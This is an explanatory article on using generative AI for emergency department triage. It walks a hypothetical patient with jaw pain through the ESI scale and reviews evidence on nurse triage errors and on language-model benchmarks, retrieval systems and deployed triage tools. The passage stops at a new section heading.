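# Emergency department triage with generative AI and a nurse who can still triage without it

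## What does a triage nurse decide, and what would a generative system add?

Emergency department triage means sorting arriving patients by how urgently each one needs care. A nurse generally does this within minutes of the patient's arrival, based on a short conversation, a look at the patient and vital signs such as heart rate and oxygen level. The nurse assigns a triage level, on most scales from 1 (most urgent) to 5, which largely determines who waits. Researchers and hospitals are now testing generative AI as a source of advice on this decision. Here, a generative system means software built on a large language model (a program trained on a lot of text to produce more of it) that reads or hears the case and writes a suggested level, a summary or reasons. Software stops, slows down and makes mistakes, so somebody in the department has to be able to triage without it. The same is true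 of any tool that assists a clinician, but triage is a good place to study the problem because the task is short and a department repeats it dozens or hundreds of times a day.

### One patient, four decisions

A hypothetical 58-year-old woman walks into the emergency department on a weekday evening, when the waiting room is full. She has had discomfort in her jaw for two hours, which she rates at 4 out of 10, and she feels sick. She has no chest pain and wonders whether a tooth is the cause. Her heart rate is 96 beats a minute, her respiratory rate is 18 breaths a minute, and her oxygen saturation is 97%.

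Most US departments would triage her with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), which sets out the current fifth version, reports that 94% of US departments use the ESI. The nurse works through four decision points in order. Levels 1 and 2 depend only on the danger to the patient. Levels 3 to 5 are for patients the nurse judges stable, and depend on how much the department will have to do before it can discharge or admit them.

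At decision point A, the nurse asks whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention, such as help with breathing, defibrillation, or adrenaline for a severe allergic reaction. Tests do not count, even urgent ones, and neither does going to the cardiac catheterisation laboratory, where doctors reopen blocked heart arteries, if the patient's circulation is stable. The woman is talking and breathing easily, so she is not level 1.

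Decision point B is the hard one. A patient belongs in level 2 if the situation is high-risk, she is newly confused or lethargic, or she is in severe pain or distress. This patient is alert, and her pain score of 4 out of 10 is well below the 7 at which a nurse should start to consider level 2. The nurse therefore has to decide whether the situation is high-risk, meaning that the patient's condition could easily worsen or her symptoms suggest something that needs fast treatment. Jaw discomfort with nausea can signal an acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood supply to the heart muscle (heart attacks are the best-known form). The association's examples of high-risk situations include active chest pain, which she does not have. But it also warns that cardiac patients may come in with nausea, vomiting, fatigue or weakness instead, and tells nurses to pay close attention to women.

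Research on symptoms supports the warning. *Symptoms of Infarction in Women*, which pooled 15 studies with 10,730 patients, found that nausea and vomiting were 1.4 times as common in women as in men during a suspected acute coronary syndrome. The review *Gender disparities in coronary artery disease* relies on a larger analysis of over a million patients, in which women had higher odds of jaw pain than men and about a third lower odds of chest pain. A nurse who knows this assigns the woman level 2 and goes no further.

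A nurse who thinks the heart an unlikely cause goes on to decision point C and counts the types of resource she will need. Blood tests are one type, no matter how many the doctor orders, and an electrocardiogram (ECG, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity) is another. Two or more types make level 3, one makes level 4 and none makes level 5. If the nurse expects a precautionary ECG and some blood tests, she is level 3. (If the nurse has settled on the tooth, an examination and a prescription count as no resources at all, and she could end up at level 5.)

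At decision point D, the nurse checks the vital signs against high-risk limits, often called danger-zone limits. For an adult, these are a heart rate above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute and an oxygen saturation below 92%. If a reading is beyond a limit, the nurse reconsiders the level but does not raise it automatically. This patient's readings are all within the limits, though her heart rate only just, so she stays at level 3. But beta blockers slow the heart and can give a normal heart rate in a patient who is quite ill, so the nurse needs to know what medications the patient takes.

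Both levels are therefore defensible at first sight. The choice depends on whether jaw discomfort and nausea in a woman of 58 suggest a possible heart attack or something that a doctor should check in due course. The association's advice leans towards level 2. It also suggests an ECG within ten minutes when chest pain is a concern, and level 2 for anyone whose ECG is abnormal, but someone has to think of extending that advice to a patient without chest pain.

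The Manchester, Canadian and Australasian scales set how soon a clinician should see a patient at each level. ESI does not, but in US practice waits still differ greatly between levels. According to ACEP Now (2023), the magazine of the American College of Emergency Physicians, high-acuity patients see a clinician within minutes, while level 3 patients, who make up 50 to 70% of arrivals, face extended waits. *Does Practice Match Protocol?* compared 126 pairs of patients triaged within ten minutes of each other. The median wait for a provider was 33 minutes for the more acute patients in the main treatment area and 76 minutes for the less acute ones in the fast track. This is not a clean comparison of level 2 with level 3, since 22% of the patients in the main area were level 3, but it suggests that the woman's level could change her wait by something like forty minutes.

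A full waiting room should not affect a patient's triage level. According to the Emergency Nurses Association, nurses in crowded departments have tended to choose a level that fits the free beds, and colleagues sometimes press them to downgrade a patient for that reason. The association dropped two questions from decision point B in the fifth version to discourage this. A level 2 patient may still have to wait when no bed is free, but an accurate level lets staff know how urgent the patient's case is.

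### How often nurses get it wrong, and what it costs

Under-triage means giving a patient a less urgent level than the condition warrants, and over-triage means giving a more urgent one. Level 3 is under-triage if the woman is having a heart attack, while level 2 is over-triage if the problem is a tooth.

Any claim that software improves triage needs a human baseline. The largest comes from Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023), whose *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* analysed 5,315,176 adult visits to 21 community emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. Re-triaging that many patients was impossible, so the study defined error by what happened afterwards. Five emergency physicians and three emergency nurses agreed on lists of treatments and events in the electronic record that show how sick a patient turned out to be, and a program compared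 these with the level the nurse had chosen. A level 3 patient counted as under-triaged if they later needed, for example, a ventilator or certain critical drugs. A level 2 or 3 patient counted as over-triaged if they used fewer than two resources. When pairs of the clinicians read 200 records without knowing how the program had classified them, agreement was 96%.

By this measure, nurses under-triaged 3.3% of visits and over-triaged 28.9%. The 3.3% understates the problem because most visitors to an emergency department are not critically ill and cannot be under-triaged by much. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses assigned only 65.9% to level 1 or 2. The other third went into the middle or bottom of the queue, including some patients with septic shock who were assigned level 3. However, Sax and colleagues thought that about two-thirds of all the under-triage they counted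 might have little clinical importance.

These verdicts are made in hindsight. Some patients will have deteriorated after a triage decision that was right when the nurse made it, and the number of tests a patient gets depends partly on the doctor. The definition also differs from ESI in a way that affects the woman with the jaw discomfort. Suppose the nurse gives her level 2, an ECG shows a heart attack, and she reaches the catheterisation laboratory fifty minutes after arriving. The nurse was right according to the fifth edition of the handbook. But Sax and colleagues counted admission to that laboratory within an hour as a lifesaving intervention, which only level 1 anticipates, so their program would record her as under-triaged. Choices like this help explain why 60.9% of the most critically ill patients in their data were classed as under-triaged. More than three-quarters of those had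 been given level 2.

The Californian study covers version 4 of the scale, and no equally large study exists yet for version 5. The Emergency Nurses Association cites lower figures from smaller studies, with 59% of levels correct overall and about 43% accuracy at decision point B, on which the woman's case depends. The two sets of figures come from different methods and should not be compared directly. The Californian study is more useful for judging a generative system because it separates the two errors and uses real patients.

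The two errors affect different people in different ways. In *Emergency Department Triage Accuracy and Delays in Care for High-Risk Conditions*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2025) applied the same definitions to 5,929 patients from the same hospitals who turned out to have one of three dangerous conditions. Among patients with aortic dissection, a tear in the wall of the body's main artery, those who were under-triaged waited 46 minutes for a scan order and spent 359 minutes in the department, compared with 37 and 295 minutes for those triaged correctly. Among patients with bleeding around the brain, scan orders came only 2.4 minutes later for those who were under-triaged, which may not matter clinically, but orders for blood-pressure drugs came 33 minutes later.

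Heart attacks were the exception. Of the 4,534 patients with an ST-elevation myocardial infarction, a heart attack that shows a characteristic pattern on the ECG, 16.1% had received level 3. Yet the time to an ECG order differed by less than a minute between under-triaged and correctly triaged patients, and the median was under five minutes in both groups. Sax and colleagues credit a protocol under which the triage nurse starts the ECG without waiting for a doctor. This is an encouraging example of a safeguard that works even when the level is wrong, but it is less reassuring for the woman in the waiting room. Nearly four in five of these patients had chest pain, and a nurse who suspects a dental problem has no reason to start the protocol. The "under-triaged" group also includes level 2 patients who reached the catheterisation laboratory unusually fast, within the hour, so the comparison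 does not show what happens specifically to heart attack patients at level 3.

Over-triage harms patients further back in the queue by giving a bed and a nurse to somebody who could have waited. If half the waiting room is level 2, the label no longer helps staff choose whom to see first. The evidence for harm is indirect. The review *Clinical and Operational Effects of Emergency Department Crowding* includes a study of 995,379 admissions in California in which the odds of dying in hospital were 5% higher when crowding was high, but that study did not measure triage, and over-triage is only one cause of crowding. A single under-triage can lead to a death, whereas a single over-triage usually makes several people wait a few extra minutes, so it makes sense to accept a good deal of over-triage to avoid some under-triage, as nurses evidently do. Nobody has established how much over-triage is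 worth accepting to prevent one under-triage, and a tool that reduces one error can easily increase the other.

The symptom research would suggest that the woman's sex puts her at greater risk of under-triage, but the triage data are mixed. In the 2023 study, women had a 19% lower relative risk of under-triage than men after adjustment, across all conditions (Black patients had an 18.5% higher risk than White patients). *Short‐Term Outcomes and Sex‐Based Analysis Following Chest Pain Presentations to Emergency Departments*, with 64,404 patients in Western Australia, found that women with chest pain more often received the less urgent categories 3 and 4. However, there was no significant difference between the sexes among matched patients who went on to have an acute coronary syndrome or died within 30 days. The study included only patients with chest pain, so it doesn't cover presentations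 like hers.

Experience does not reduce every kind of triage error either. *The effect of emergency department nurse experience on triage decision making* (Levis-Elmelech, Schwartz and Bitan, 2022) compared ESI levels with where patients went after the emergency department, using 18,321 records from one large hospital. Experienced nurses over-triaged less and were better at identifying patients who could wait, but they misclassified more of the urgent ones. Where patients go next is a crude measure of how urgent they were, but the result raises doubts about any plan that automatically makes the most senior nurse on shift the safeguard.

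In *Clinical decision-making*, Egoda Kapuralalage, Chan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 78 triage nurses at an Australian hospital about cognitive bias and gave them six written cases. About 82% showed anchoring, or sticking too close to a first impression, and 63% showed availability bias, or judging by the examples that come most easily to mind. None of the biases in the survey was a statistically significant predictor of triage accuracy. A study of 78 nurses and six cases could easily miss a moderate effect, so this result supports little more than caution about blaming bias.

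### Generative systems and predictive tools

Triage software predates the current language models. Most of the tools in the research literature are predictive triage tools, machine-learning models that use recorded data such as age, vital signs and past visits to produce a risk score. *Artificial intelligence in emergency department triage* (Kim, Nam and Lee, 2025) reviews eight studies, published up to 2024, of models that estimated the chance of outcomes such as intensive care, hospital admission or death. The usual measure of success was the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome than to one who does not. Random scoring gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The best model in the review reached 0.96, against 0.85 for conventional triage in the same comparison.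 Most of the studies used old records, so they measured how well the models ranked past patients but not how nurses would use the risk scores.

Generative systems differ from predictive tools in their output. Some predictive tools read free text, such as the nurse's note, but they still produce a score. For the woman with the jaw discomfort, a predictive tool might show a 3% risk of intensive care. A generative system might write that she has jaw pain of probable dental origin with stable vital signs, and propose level 3. It can also use details that have no field in the record, such as her remark that the discomfort began while she was climbing the stairs, and it can ask her about them. One product may well contain both.

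Some triage nurses want a system to explain its judgements. Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications*, interviewed 18 triage nurses at two Shanghai hospitals in late 2025, ten of whom had used some kind of intelligent triage system. The nurses liked the speed and consistency, but worried about complex cases, privacy and a clumsy system at peak hours. One said she could not trust a judgement without knowing the logic behind it. A generative system will write an explanation on request, but that explanation may not describe how the software actually reached its triage level, and a nurse with a queue has little time to check.

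### What the nurse takes over

"AI at triage" can mean several different jobs, and they leave very different gaps behind when the software stops.

| Job of the generative system | What it does for the 58-year-old | What the nurse takes over if it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising the record | Condenses old notes and lists her medicines | Finding the few facts that change the level, such as heart disease or a beta blocker, in the record or by asking her |
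| Prompting questions | Reminds the nurse to ask about breathlessness, sweating and exertion | Knowing which questions a sore jaw calls for |
| Suggesting a level | Proposes level 2 or 3, with reasons | All four decision points, with the written scale and the patient |
| Checking the nurse's level | Flags a level 3 that it would have made a 2 | The second look, alone or with a colleague; the level itself already exists |
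| Interviewing the patient alone | Takes her history at a kiosk or on her phone before any nurse meets her | The whole encounter, for her and for everyone else in the middle of an interview |

A stoppage takes away the least when the system only checks the nurse's decision, because the nurse has already made it and most departments do not have such a check today. When the system suggests a level, the loss depends largely on whether the nurse records one before or after seeing the suggestion, because only a nurse who decides first is already doing the work that a stoppage would require. Even prompted questions may settle the decision for this patient, since level 2 may be obvious once somebody has asked about exertion and sweating.

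A system that interviews patients without a nurse creates a different problem when it stops on a busy evening. The nurse then has to triage a roomful of people at once, including some who have already told their story to the system. That takes time as well as skill, so the department also needs more staff.

All of this assumes that the staff know the system has stopped. Such a service loss, in which no usable answer arrives, is easier to plan for than an unnoticed error, because the nurse can see from the blank screen that it is time to take over. An unnoticed error is a plausible wrong answer from a system that appears to be working normally, such as "probable dental pain, stable, level 3" for a patient whose pain comes from the heart. Nothing alerts anyone to take over, so the only protection is a person who would have thought of the heart without help. A department therefore has to decide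 which failures its workflow must survive, and whose skill it will rely on. During a stoppage, it can call a colleague from the next room and hand out paper forms. A plausible wrong level is harder to handle, because the nurse already with the patient has to recognize the error.

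## How accurate and consistent are current systems at triage?

Most tests of generative systems at triage use past cases. Researchers give a model the staff's notes on a patient, ask for a triage level and compare it with the level a nurse or doctor chose. Agreement ranges from little better than chance to about the level found between two senior nurses. Much of this variation comes from how researchers designed the tests.

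### What kappa measures

Percentage agreement is the obvious score, but it treats a one-level miss like a four-level miss. It also flatters a system that gives every patient level 3, since so many patients are level 3. Most studies therefore use quadratic-weighted kappa, which compares the disagreement between two raters with the disagreement that chance would produce. Lansiaux (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments*, uses the standard form:

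$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,E_{ij}}, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{(i-j)^2}{(k-1)^2}$$

Here $O_{ij}$ is the number of patients whom the nurse put at level *i* and the system put at level *j*, $E_{ij}$ is the number expected if the two sets of levels were unrelated, and *k* is the number of levels. On a five-level scale, the weight is 0 for an exact match, 1/16 for a one-level miss, 4/16 for a two-level miss and 1 for confusing level 1 with level 5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A system that assigns level 3 to every patient also gets a kappa of 0.

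Suppose a nurse has sorted ten patients, two into each level. A system assigns the same levels, except that it gives one level 3 patient level 5. The observed disagreement is the weight for that patient, (3 − 5)²/16 = 0.25. If the system's ten answers were assigned to the patients at random, the expected disagreement would be 2.75, so kappa is 1 − 0.25/2.75, or 0.91. Kappa would be 0.98 if the system had given that patient level 4, and 0.91 again if it had given level 1.

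Kappa is the same for a system that sends a level 3 patient to the back of the queue and for one that calls the resuscitation team for her. This holds for any set of patients, because swapping the nurse's levels with the system's turns every under-triage into an over-triage and leaves kappa unchanged.

In *Domain-Adapted Small Language Models for Reliable Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) used 353 visits to a children's hospital to test models small enough for a hospital to run on its own computers. When Qwen2.5-7B worked from the raw triage notes, its rating differed from the nurse's 59.4% of the time. Having it first condense each note into a short summary and work from that reduced disagreement to 51.7%, but raised under-triage from 6.0% to 20.7%. A safety officer would therefore consider the summaries a step backwards, even though they improved overall agreement.

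Agreement with a nurse also doesn't show that a triage decision is right. A system that perfectly copied the nurses in the Californian study would score 1 despite repeating all their mistakes, while one that caught the critically ill patients they missed would score lower. Aljohani and colleagues acknowledge this and claim only to measure how well a model reproduces routine triage.

Some studies use a panel of experts as the standard instead of the original nurse, which helps, although experts disagree too. In Lansiaux's study in Lille, three senior emergency physicians independently assigned levels to 657 recorded triage interviews and differed on 23.6% of them before discussing them. The original nurses agreed poorly with the physicians' consensus, and a model agreed much better, with a kappa of 0.80. That model was a classifier built on a small French language model rather than a generative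 system. Lansiaux also reports severe overfitting, meaning the model had largely memorised its training cases, so the result is little evidence of how it would perform on new patients.

### Sixteen models in Germany

*Performance evaluation and benchmarking across 16 large language models* (Benning, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026), a preprint, tested 16 models on all 16,107 adult walk-in visits to one German university emergency department between October 2023 and February 2024. It gave the models the complaint, vital signs and other triage notes, and compared their ESI levels with the nurses'. Agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.18 to 0.75. The abstract does not name the models, so readers cannot tell from it whether the low scores came from older ones.

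Only a stepwise prompt reached the top of that range, at 0.747. This type of prompt makes the model work through the scale in order instead of answering at once. Benning and colleagues conclude that this kind of guidance seems to matter more than a model's size or design. They also asked the models whether each patient belonged in the emergency department or in an urgent care practice, and no kappa exceeded 0.30 on that question.

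A system can give a confidence level with each suggestion, and a nurse might reasonably use it to decide which suggestions to check more closely. Calibration error measures how far these confidence levels are from the system's actual accuracy. Researchers group the answers by confidence, compare the confidence in each group with the share of correct answers, and average the gaps, weighting larger groups more heavily. If a model gives 90% confidence for 100 patients and matches the nurse on 65 of them, the gap for that group is 0.25. Benning and colleagues found average gaps between 0.099 and 0.355, and most of the models were overconfident. A nurse who double-checked only the suggestions with low confidence would miss many of the questionable ones.

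Benning and colleagues also tested whether the models gave the same output when run again, and found substantial variation in 23% of cases. For the 58-year-old woman with jaw discomfort, whose level is a close call, that could mean level 2 on one run and level 3 on the next. Nurses also disagree with one another about such patients, but a nurse who asks the system once sees a single confident answer and can't tell that a second request might have produced a different one.

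### Seven models in Thessaloniki

The largest of these studies, *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, used 39,375 cases recorded at a university hospital in Thessaloniki between June 2024 and July 2025. Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026) turned the Greek records into anonymous English case descriptions and gave them to seven models from 2025. They compared the models with physicians because 25 emergency physicians did the triage at this hospital.

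| Model | Weighted kappa against the physicians' ESI levels |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 |

(Claude Sonnet 4's value is also about 0.467 in the abstract, but it is 0.402 in the results section.) Values from 0.41 to 0.60 conventionally count as moderate agreement, so even the best two models reached only moderate agreement. All seven tended to over-triage compared with the physicians. Nedos and colleagues did not follow up the patients, so nobody can tell how often the more cautious level was better.

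The figures also leave out answers that a nurse could not have used. Nedos and colleagues excluded any output in the wrong format or with an invented clinic name, which removed 2.1% of cases for GPT-5 Thinking and 9.6% for DeepSeek. DeepSeek had the best agreement but failed most often to produce a usable answer. This matters little in a research study, but at a triage desk it would be a small loss of service, leaving the nurse without a usable answer for about one patient in ten.

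It is unclear why the best score here is so far below the German one. Nedos and colleagues used a single prompt for every model. It named the ESI algorithm without explaining it, and also asked for a referral clinic and an admission forecast. The translation, the physicians' labels and the mix of patients may also have contributed. Kappa depends on that mix because when most patients are level 3, chance produces little disagreement, so each error lowers kappa more.

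### Retrieval in Hong Kong

The best result on real records comes from Wong and Wong (2026), in *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage*. They added retrieval to DeepSeek-V3. For each patient, the software finds the relevant sections of Hong Kong's triage guidelines and similar cases among 3,000 other visits, and the model then uses this material to propose a triage level with reasons.

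Wong and Wong tested the system on 236 visits to one hospital. Senior triage nurses, who saw only the information available at triage, set the correct levels by consensus. The system's agreement with those levels (kappa) was 0.902 with retrieval and 0.801 without it, while the senior nurses' agreement with each other was 0.887. Retrieval raised exact matches from 54.2% to 80.2%. When they grouped the five levels into three broad bands, over-triage fell from 28.8% to 12.7% of patients with retrieval. Under-triage fell from four patients to three, so nearly all of the improvement came from reducing over-triage.

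The study also compared triage decisions with what later happened to the patients, which avoids relying on labels. Of 130 patients whose illness turned out to be serious, the system had flagged 124 as high-risk and the original triage nurses had flagged 117. This is the most encouraging result in the literature on generative triage, but the difference is seven patients at one hospital, and the system's developers also evaluated it.

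Their pilot study shows why kappas should be compared with caution. They measured the models against the levels clinicians had assigned in routine work, and the kappas were only about 0.75 with retrieval and 0.50 without. The patients and the size of the case database also differed, but cleaner reference labels probably explain some of the improvement since the pilot. A department that tests a product against its own nurses' routine levels should expect a lower score than the advertised one.

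Wong and Wong set the model to pick its most probable output each time, which reduces random variation, and overall accuracy hardly changed between runs. This is somewhat reassuring, but individual patients could still be triaged correctly in one run and wrongly in another. The system also took about a minute per patient, which is a long time for a nurse with a queue.

### When the model has to follow a conversation

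In all these tests, the model gets a finished record. A nurse at the desk instead hears the complaint first, then gets the answers to her questions and the vital signs, and writes the note at the end. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (September 2026), Srirag, Zhao and colleagues tested how a model triages when it gets the information in that order.

The researchers took 425 records from a US research database of emergency visits, with roughly equal numbers for each ESI level, and asked six models to assign a level from each complete record. They then gave the models simulated conversations between a nurse and a patient, which other software had generated from the records. Each model had to name a level after the first four turns, which contain the chief complaint (the patient's main reason for coming), and again after a quarter, half, three-quarters and all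 of the remaining turns. Two clinicians with long emergency experience also wrote 50 conversations as a check on the generated ones.

| Model | Complete record | First four turns, simulated | Whole conversation, simulated | Whole conversation, written by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.701 | 0.392 | 0.346 | 0.507 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.592 | 0.316 | 0.332 | 0.481 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.629 | 0.473 | 0.457 | 0.629 |
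| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.612 | 0.385 | 0.339 | 0.580 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.638 | 0.461 | 0.391 | 0.544 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 0.604 | 0.448 | 0.347 | 0.614 |

Every model did much worse on the simulated conversations than with the complete record. Adding the turns after the first four did not help, although a nurse would expect it to, since those turns contain the vital signs and medical history. Five of the six kappas fell slightly between the first four turns and the end, and for the two Qwen models the fall was larger than chance would explain.

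Srirag and colleagues removed parts of the conversation to find out which ones the models relied on. Removing the first four turns lowered kappa by 0.02 to 0.21 at the first checkpoint, while removing blocks of later turns made almost no difference. They call this anchoring on the chief complaint. The evidence for that mechanism is weaker than the paper's title suggests, because by the end of the conversation removing the first four turns lowered kappa by only 0.01 to 0.09, and for three of the models that drop could have been due to chance. It is safer to conclude that the models gained little from the later turns.

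When asked, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 could list warning signs from the later turns, and they found more of them in the sicker patients, so the models had not simply overlooked the information. But in the four models whose internal probabilities Srirag and colleagues could measure, the probability of the correct triage level fell as the simulated conversation went on, typically to between a half and a sixth of its starting value. On the conversations written by clinicians, it fell in three of the four.

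More detailed prompting did not fix this. All six models had lower final scores on the simulated conversations when they were told to extract the findings, make a plan and then apply the scale, and also when their extended reasoning was switched on. This seems to contradict the German result, possibly because Srirag and colleagues had already written out the ESI rules in their basic prompt, so the models had the most useful part of the guidance from the start.

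Those rules mistakenly required the models to raise a level 3 patient to level 2 whenever a vital sign crossed a danger-zone limit, whereas under the ESI handbook the nurse only has to reconsider the level. This may have pushed some answers towards level 2. It does not explain why every model under-triaged level 1 patients, or the drop from records to conversations, since the models used the same rules for both.

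In the simulated conversations, the six models also agreed with each other more than with the correct levels, with an average pairwise kappa of about 0.7. They tended to make the same mistakes, so a second model would be a poor substitute for a second nurse.

### Three clinicians and fifty conversations

Srirag and colleagues then let the models choose at each checkpoint whether to commit to a level or wait for more information. On 50 of the simulated conversations, the best model, Gemma-4-31B, reached a kappa of 0.295, against 0.280 for GPT-5.5 and 0.215 for Claude Opus 4.6. Three clinicians working under the same rules scored 0.887, 0.929 and 0.943. (In the abstract, the top of their range is 0.929.) The clinicians generally waited longer before committing.

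One of the three was a nurse with a year in emergency care, and the others were doctors with two years and three months of it. The nurse scored highest, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to use ordinary staff as the human fallback, but one nurse is too few to generalize from.

The gap between the clinicians and the models is suspiciously wide. All three clinicians are co-authors of the paper. Their agreement with the recorded levels also matches or exceeds the agreement between the senior nurses in Hong Kong, which is odd because real triage nurses assigned the recorded levels in a hurry. The software that generated the conversations worked from cases with known levels, so it may have made the right answer easier to spot than it would be in real life. But that should have helped the models too, which makes their poor results harder to excuse.

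The figure of 0.295 is the worst case, however. The same model scored 0.457 on all 425 simulated conversations when it had to answer at the end, and 0.629 on the ones that clinicians wrote, which equals its score on complete records. Because clinicians wrote only 50 of the conversations, the 0.629 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.37 to 0.83. In both sets, the models did not clearly improve as they received more information. For the woman with the jaw discomfort, the worry is that a model will attribute it to a bad tooth from her opening words and keep that answer after she mentions the stairs.

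Simulated dialogue has other limits. A simulated patient answers the question, does not cry or fall asleep, and has no relative who keeps interrupting. Grey skin, sweating and laboured breathing appear in the transcript only if somebody writes them in. The models in this study did not choose the questions, so the study did not test whether a system would have asked about exertion. *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Emergency Triage Using Synthetic Clinical Dialogues* (Albalawi, Alotaibi and colleagues, 2026) also relies on artificial conversations.

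Privacy rules make recordings of real triage conversations hard to get. *Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) used real conversations from three Korean hospitals, but only for patients who were not critically ill. In Lille, Lansiaux had usable recordings for fewer than 1% of visits, made by fewer than ten volunteer nurses, probably at calmer moments. Real recordings can therefore leave out the patients and hours for which triage is hardest.

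All the figures so far are for particular models, and models change faster than researchers can collect cases. Newer models have had some testing, but on a much narrower task than sorting a waiting room. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*, Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested six systems, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and DeepSeek V4, on 50 written cases of urological emergencies, some with misleading details. A newer model may well follow a conversation better, but a hospital that wants to rely on this needs to test that model on that task.

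### Why a good diagnosis is not yet a triage level

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) included a test of diagnosis from real emergency records, in which the model compared well with physicians. This result is consistent with the weak triage scores, because naming a disease and setting a priority are different tasks, but news of it may have given readers a more favorable picture of AI triage.

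In a diagnosis test, a model succeeds if it names the disease the patient turns out to have. Triage depends on what could go wrong while the patient waits. Suppose the woman with the jaw discomfort has a 90% chance of a dental problem and a 10% chance of a heart attack. A dental problem is the most likely diagnosis, but the right triage level is still 2, because waiting could kill her if she is having a heart attack. A nurse can choose that level without knowing the diagnosis. A model that correctly ranks a heart attack as the second most likely diagnosis can still make the mistake of sending her to the waiting room.

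Patients with the same disease can also belong at different triage levels. One patient with asthma may need help breathing at once, while another has run out of inhalers. A diagnosis alone also does not determine the number of resources a patient will need, which separates ESI levels 3 to 5.

The Thessaloniki results show the difference within a single model. Nedos and colleagues also asked where each patient should go, and scored the answers with the F1 score, which is 1 when a model finds every patient who belongs in a category and wrongly adds none. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.87 for ophthalmology and 0.74 for cardiology. For the shock room, which takes the sickest patients, it scored 0.19, and for the fast track, which takes the least sick, 0.24. It was good at telling which part of the body was in trouble, and poor at telling how much trouble it was in. (It also scored 0.02 for orthopaedics,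 so the pattern has exceptions.)

### Evidence from working departments

Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and digital triage published up to the end of 2025. In the four studies of adult emergency patients that they could combine, the models ranked patients by risk well, with a pooled area under the curve of 0.874. The reviewers concluded that such figures do not establish better outcomes or readiness for use. They also projected 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. This projection depends on assumptions about thresholds and case mix, and no hospital has observed these results.

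Running a generative model alongside real triage is a step beyond testing it on old records. *Safety and accuracy of AI in triaging patients in the emergency department* did this at King Saud Medical City in Riyadh. A physician triaged each patient, and a research assistant then entered the same details into ChatGPT, running GPT-4. If the two disagreed, a consultant who did not know either answer decided. The model was tested on patients as they arrived but had no influence on their care. Because the consultant saw only the disagreements, a wrong answer that the physician and the model agreed on would have counted as correct.

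Whether advice from a generative system improves people's triage must be tested separately. In an early test, Masanneck, Schmidt and colleagues gave such advice to doctors without triage training, whose triage did not significantly improve (*Triage Performance Across Large Language Models, ChatGPT, and Untrained Doctors*, 2024). The models tested are now old. Most of the evidence on patients whose care was influenced by a tool comes from other kinds of software.

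The biggest such study concerns TriageGO, a predictive triage tool that also recommends a level. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence–Based Triage Decision Support on Emergency Department Care* (Taylor and colleagues, 2025) compared a total of 174,648 visits from before and after the tool was introduced. With that many visits, chance is unlikely to explain a change, but causes other than the tool still could. Staffing, the mix of patients and the number of free inpatient beds can all shift between the two periods, and a department that installs new triage software often retrains its nurses at the same time.

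Taylor and colleagues also grouped the nurses by how often they agreed with the tool. This comparison does not by itself show that following more of the advice brought more benefit, because the nurses decided when to agree. A nurse who agrees often may be following the tool, or may be a good triage nurse who would have chosen the same levels alone. To separate the two, a study would need to record the level each nurse chose before seeing the tool's.

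Commercial ties are another reason to want independent confirmation. Taylor also co-wrote *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026), an economic evaluation of AI triage support at several US sites. His co-authors on that paper include staff of Danaher Diagnostics, part of a company that sells medical technology to hospitals. Such ties are common in medical research and do not make a result wrong.

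The most dramatic claim comes from *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-supported Triage Systems on Emergency Department Management* (Boğa, 2026), which compared Infermedica, ESI and the Manchester scale at a very busy public hospital in Istanbul over 23 days in autumn 2024, with 6,000 adults in each group. Infermedica takes a few symptoms, asks follow-up questions and uses a medical knowledge base to recommend a level of urgency. Boğa reports that patients triaged with Infermedica had 61% lower odds of dying in the department than those triaged with the Manchester scale, and that 4.4% had complications, compared with 10.3%.

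These differences are too large to accept without question. According to the abstract, patients were randomised, but the methods section is less clear. A computer picked 18,000 eligible patients from the hospital's records, and they were then divided among the three systems while controlling for age and sex. If that division was not random, the groups may have differed in how sick they were. Boğa adjusted for vital signs and existing illnesses, but says that the study could not firmly establish cause and effect.

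The implied number of deaths is also puzzling. Boğa excluded patients who had unstable vital signs or needed immediate lifesaving treatment, so deaths in the department should have been rare. Yet the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is only 0.32 to 0.47. With two groups of 6,000, an interval that narrow would normally require around 500 deaths, or roughly one patient in 24.

Even with perfect randomisation, the comparison would have two weaknesses. The hospital normally uses a three-colour system, and its nurses had to learn all three methods for the study, so the study did not compare Infermedica with a scale they knew well. The patients also presumably shared the same doctors and beds. If Infermedica moved its patients up the queue, it moved others down, including some in the comparison groups, which would exaggerate its benefit. A fairer trial would switch the whole department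 between methods for weeks at a time, in random order, and compare all patients.

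## In what ways can the system fail, and which failures will a nurse notice?

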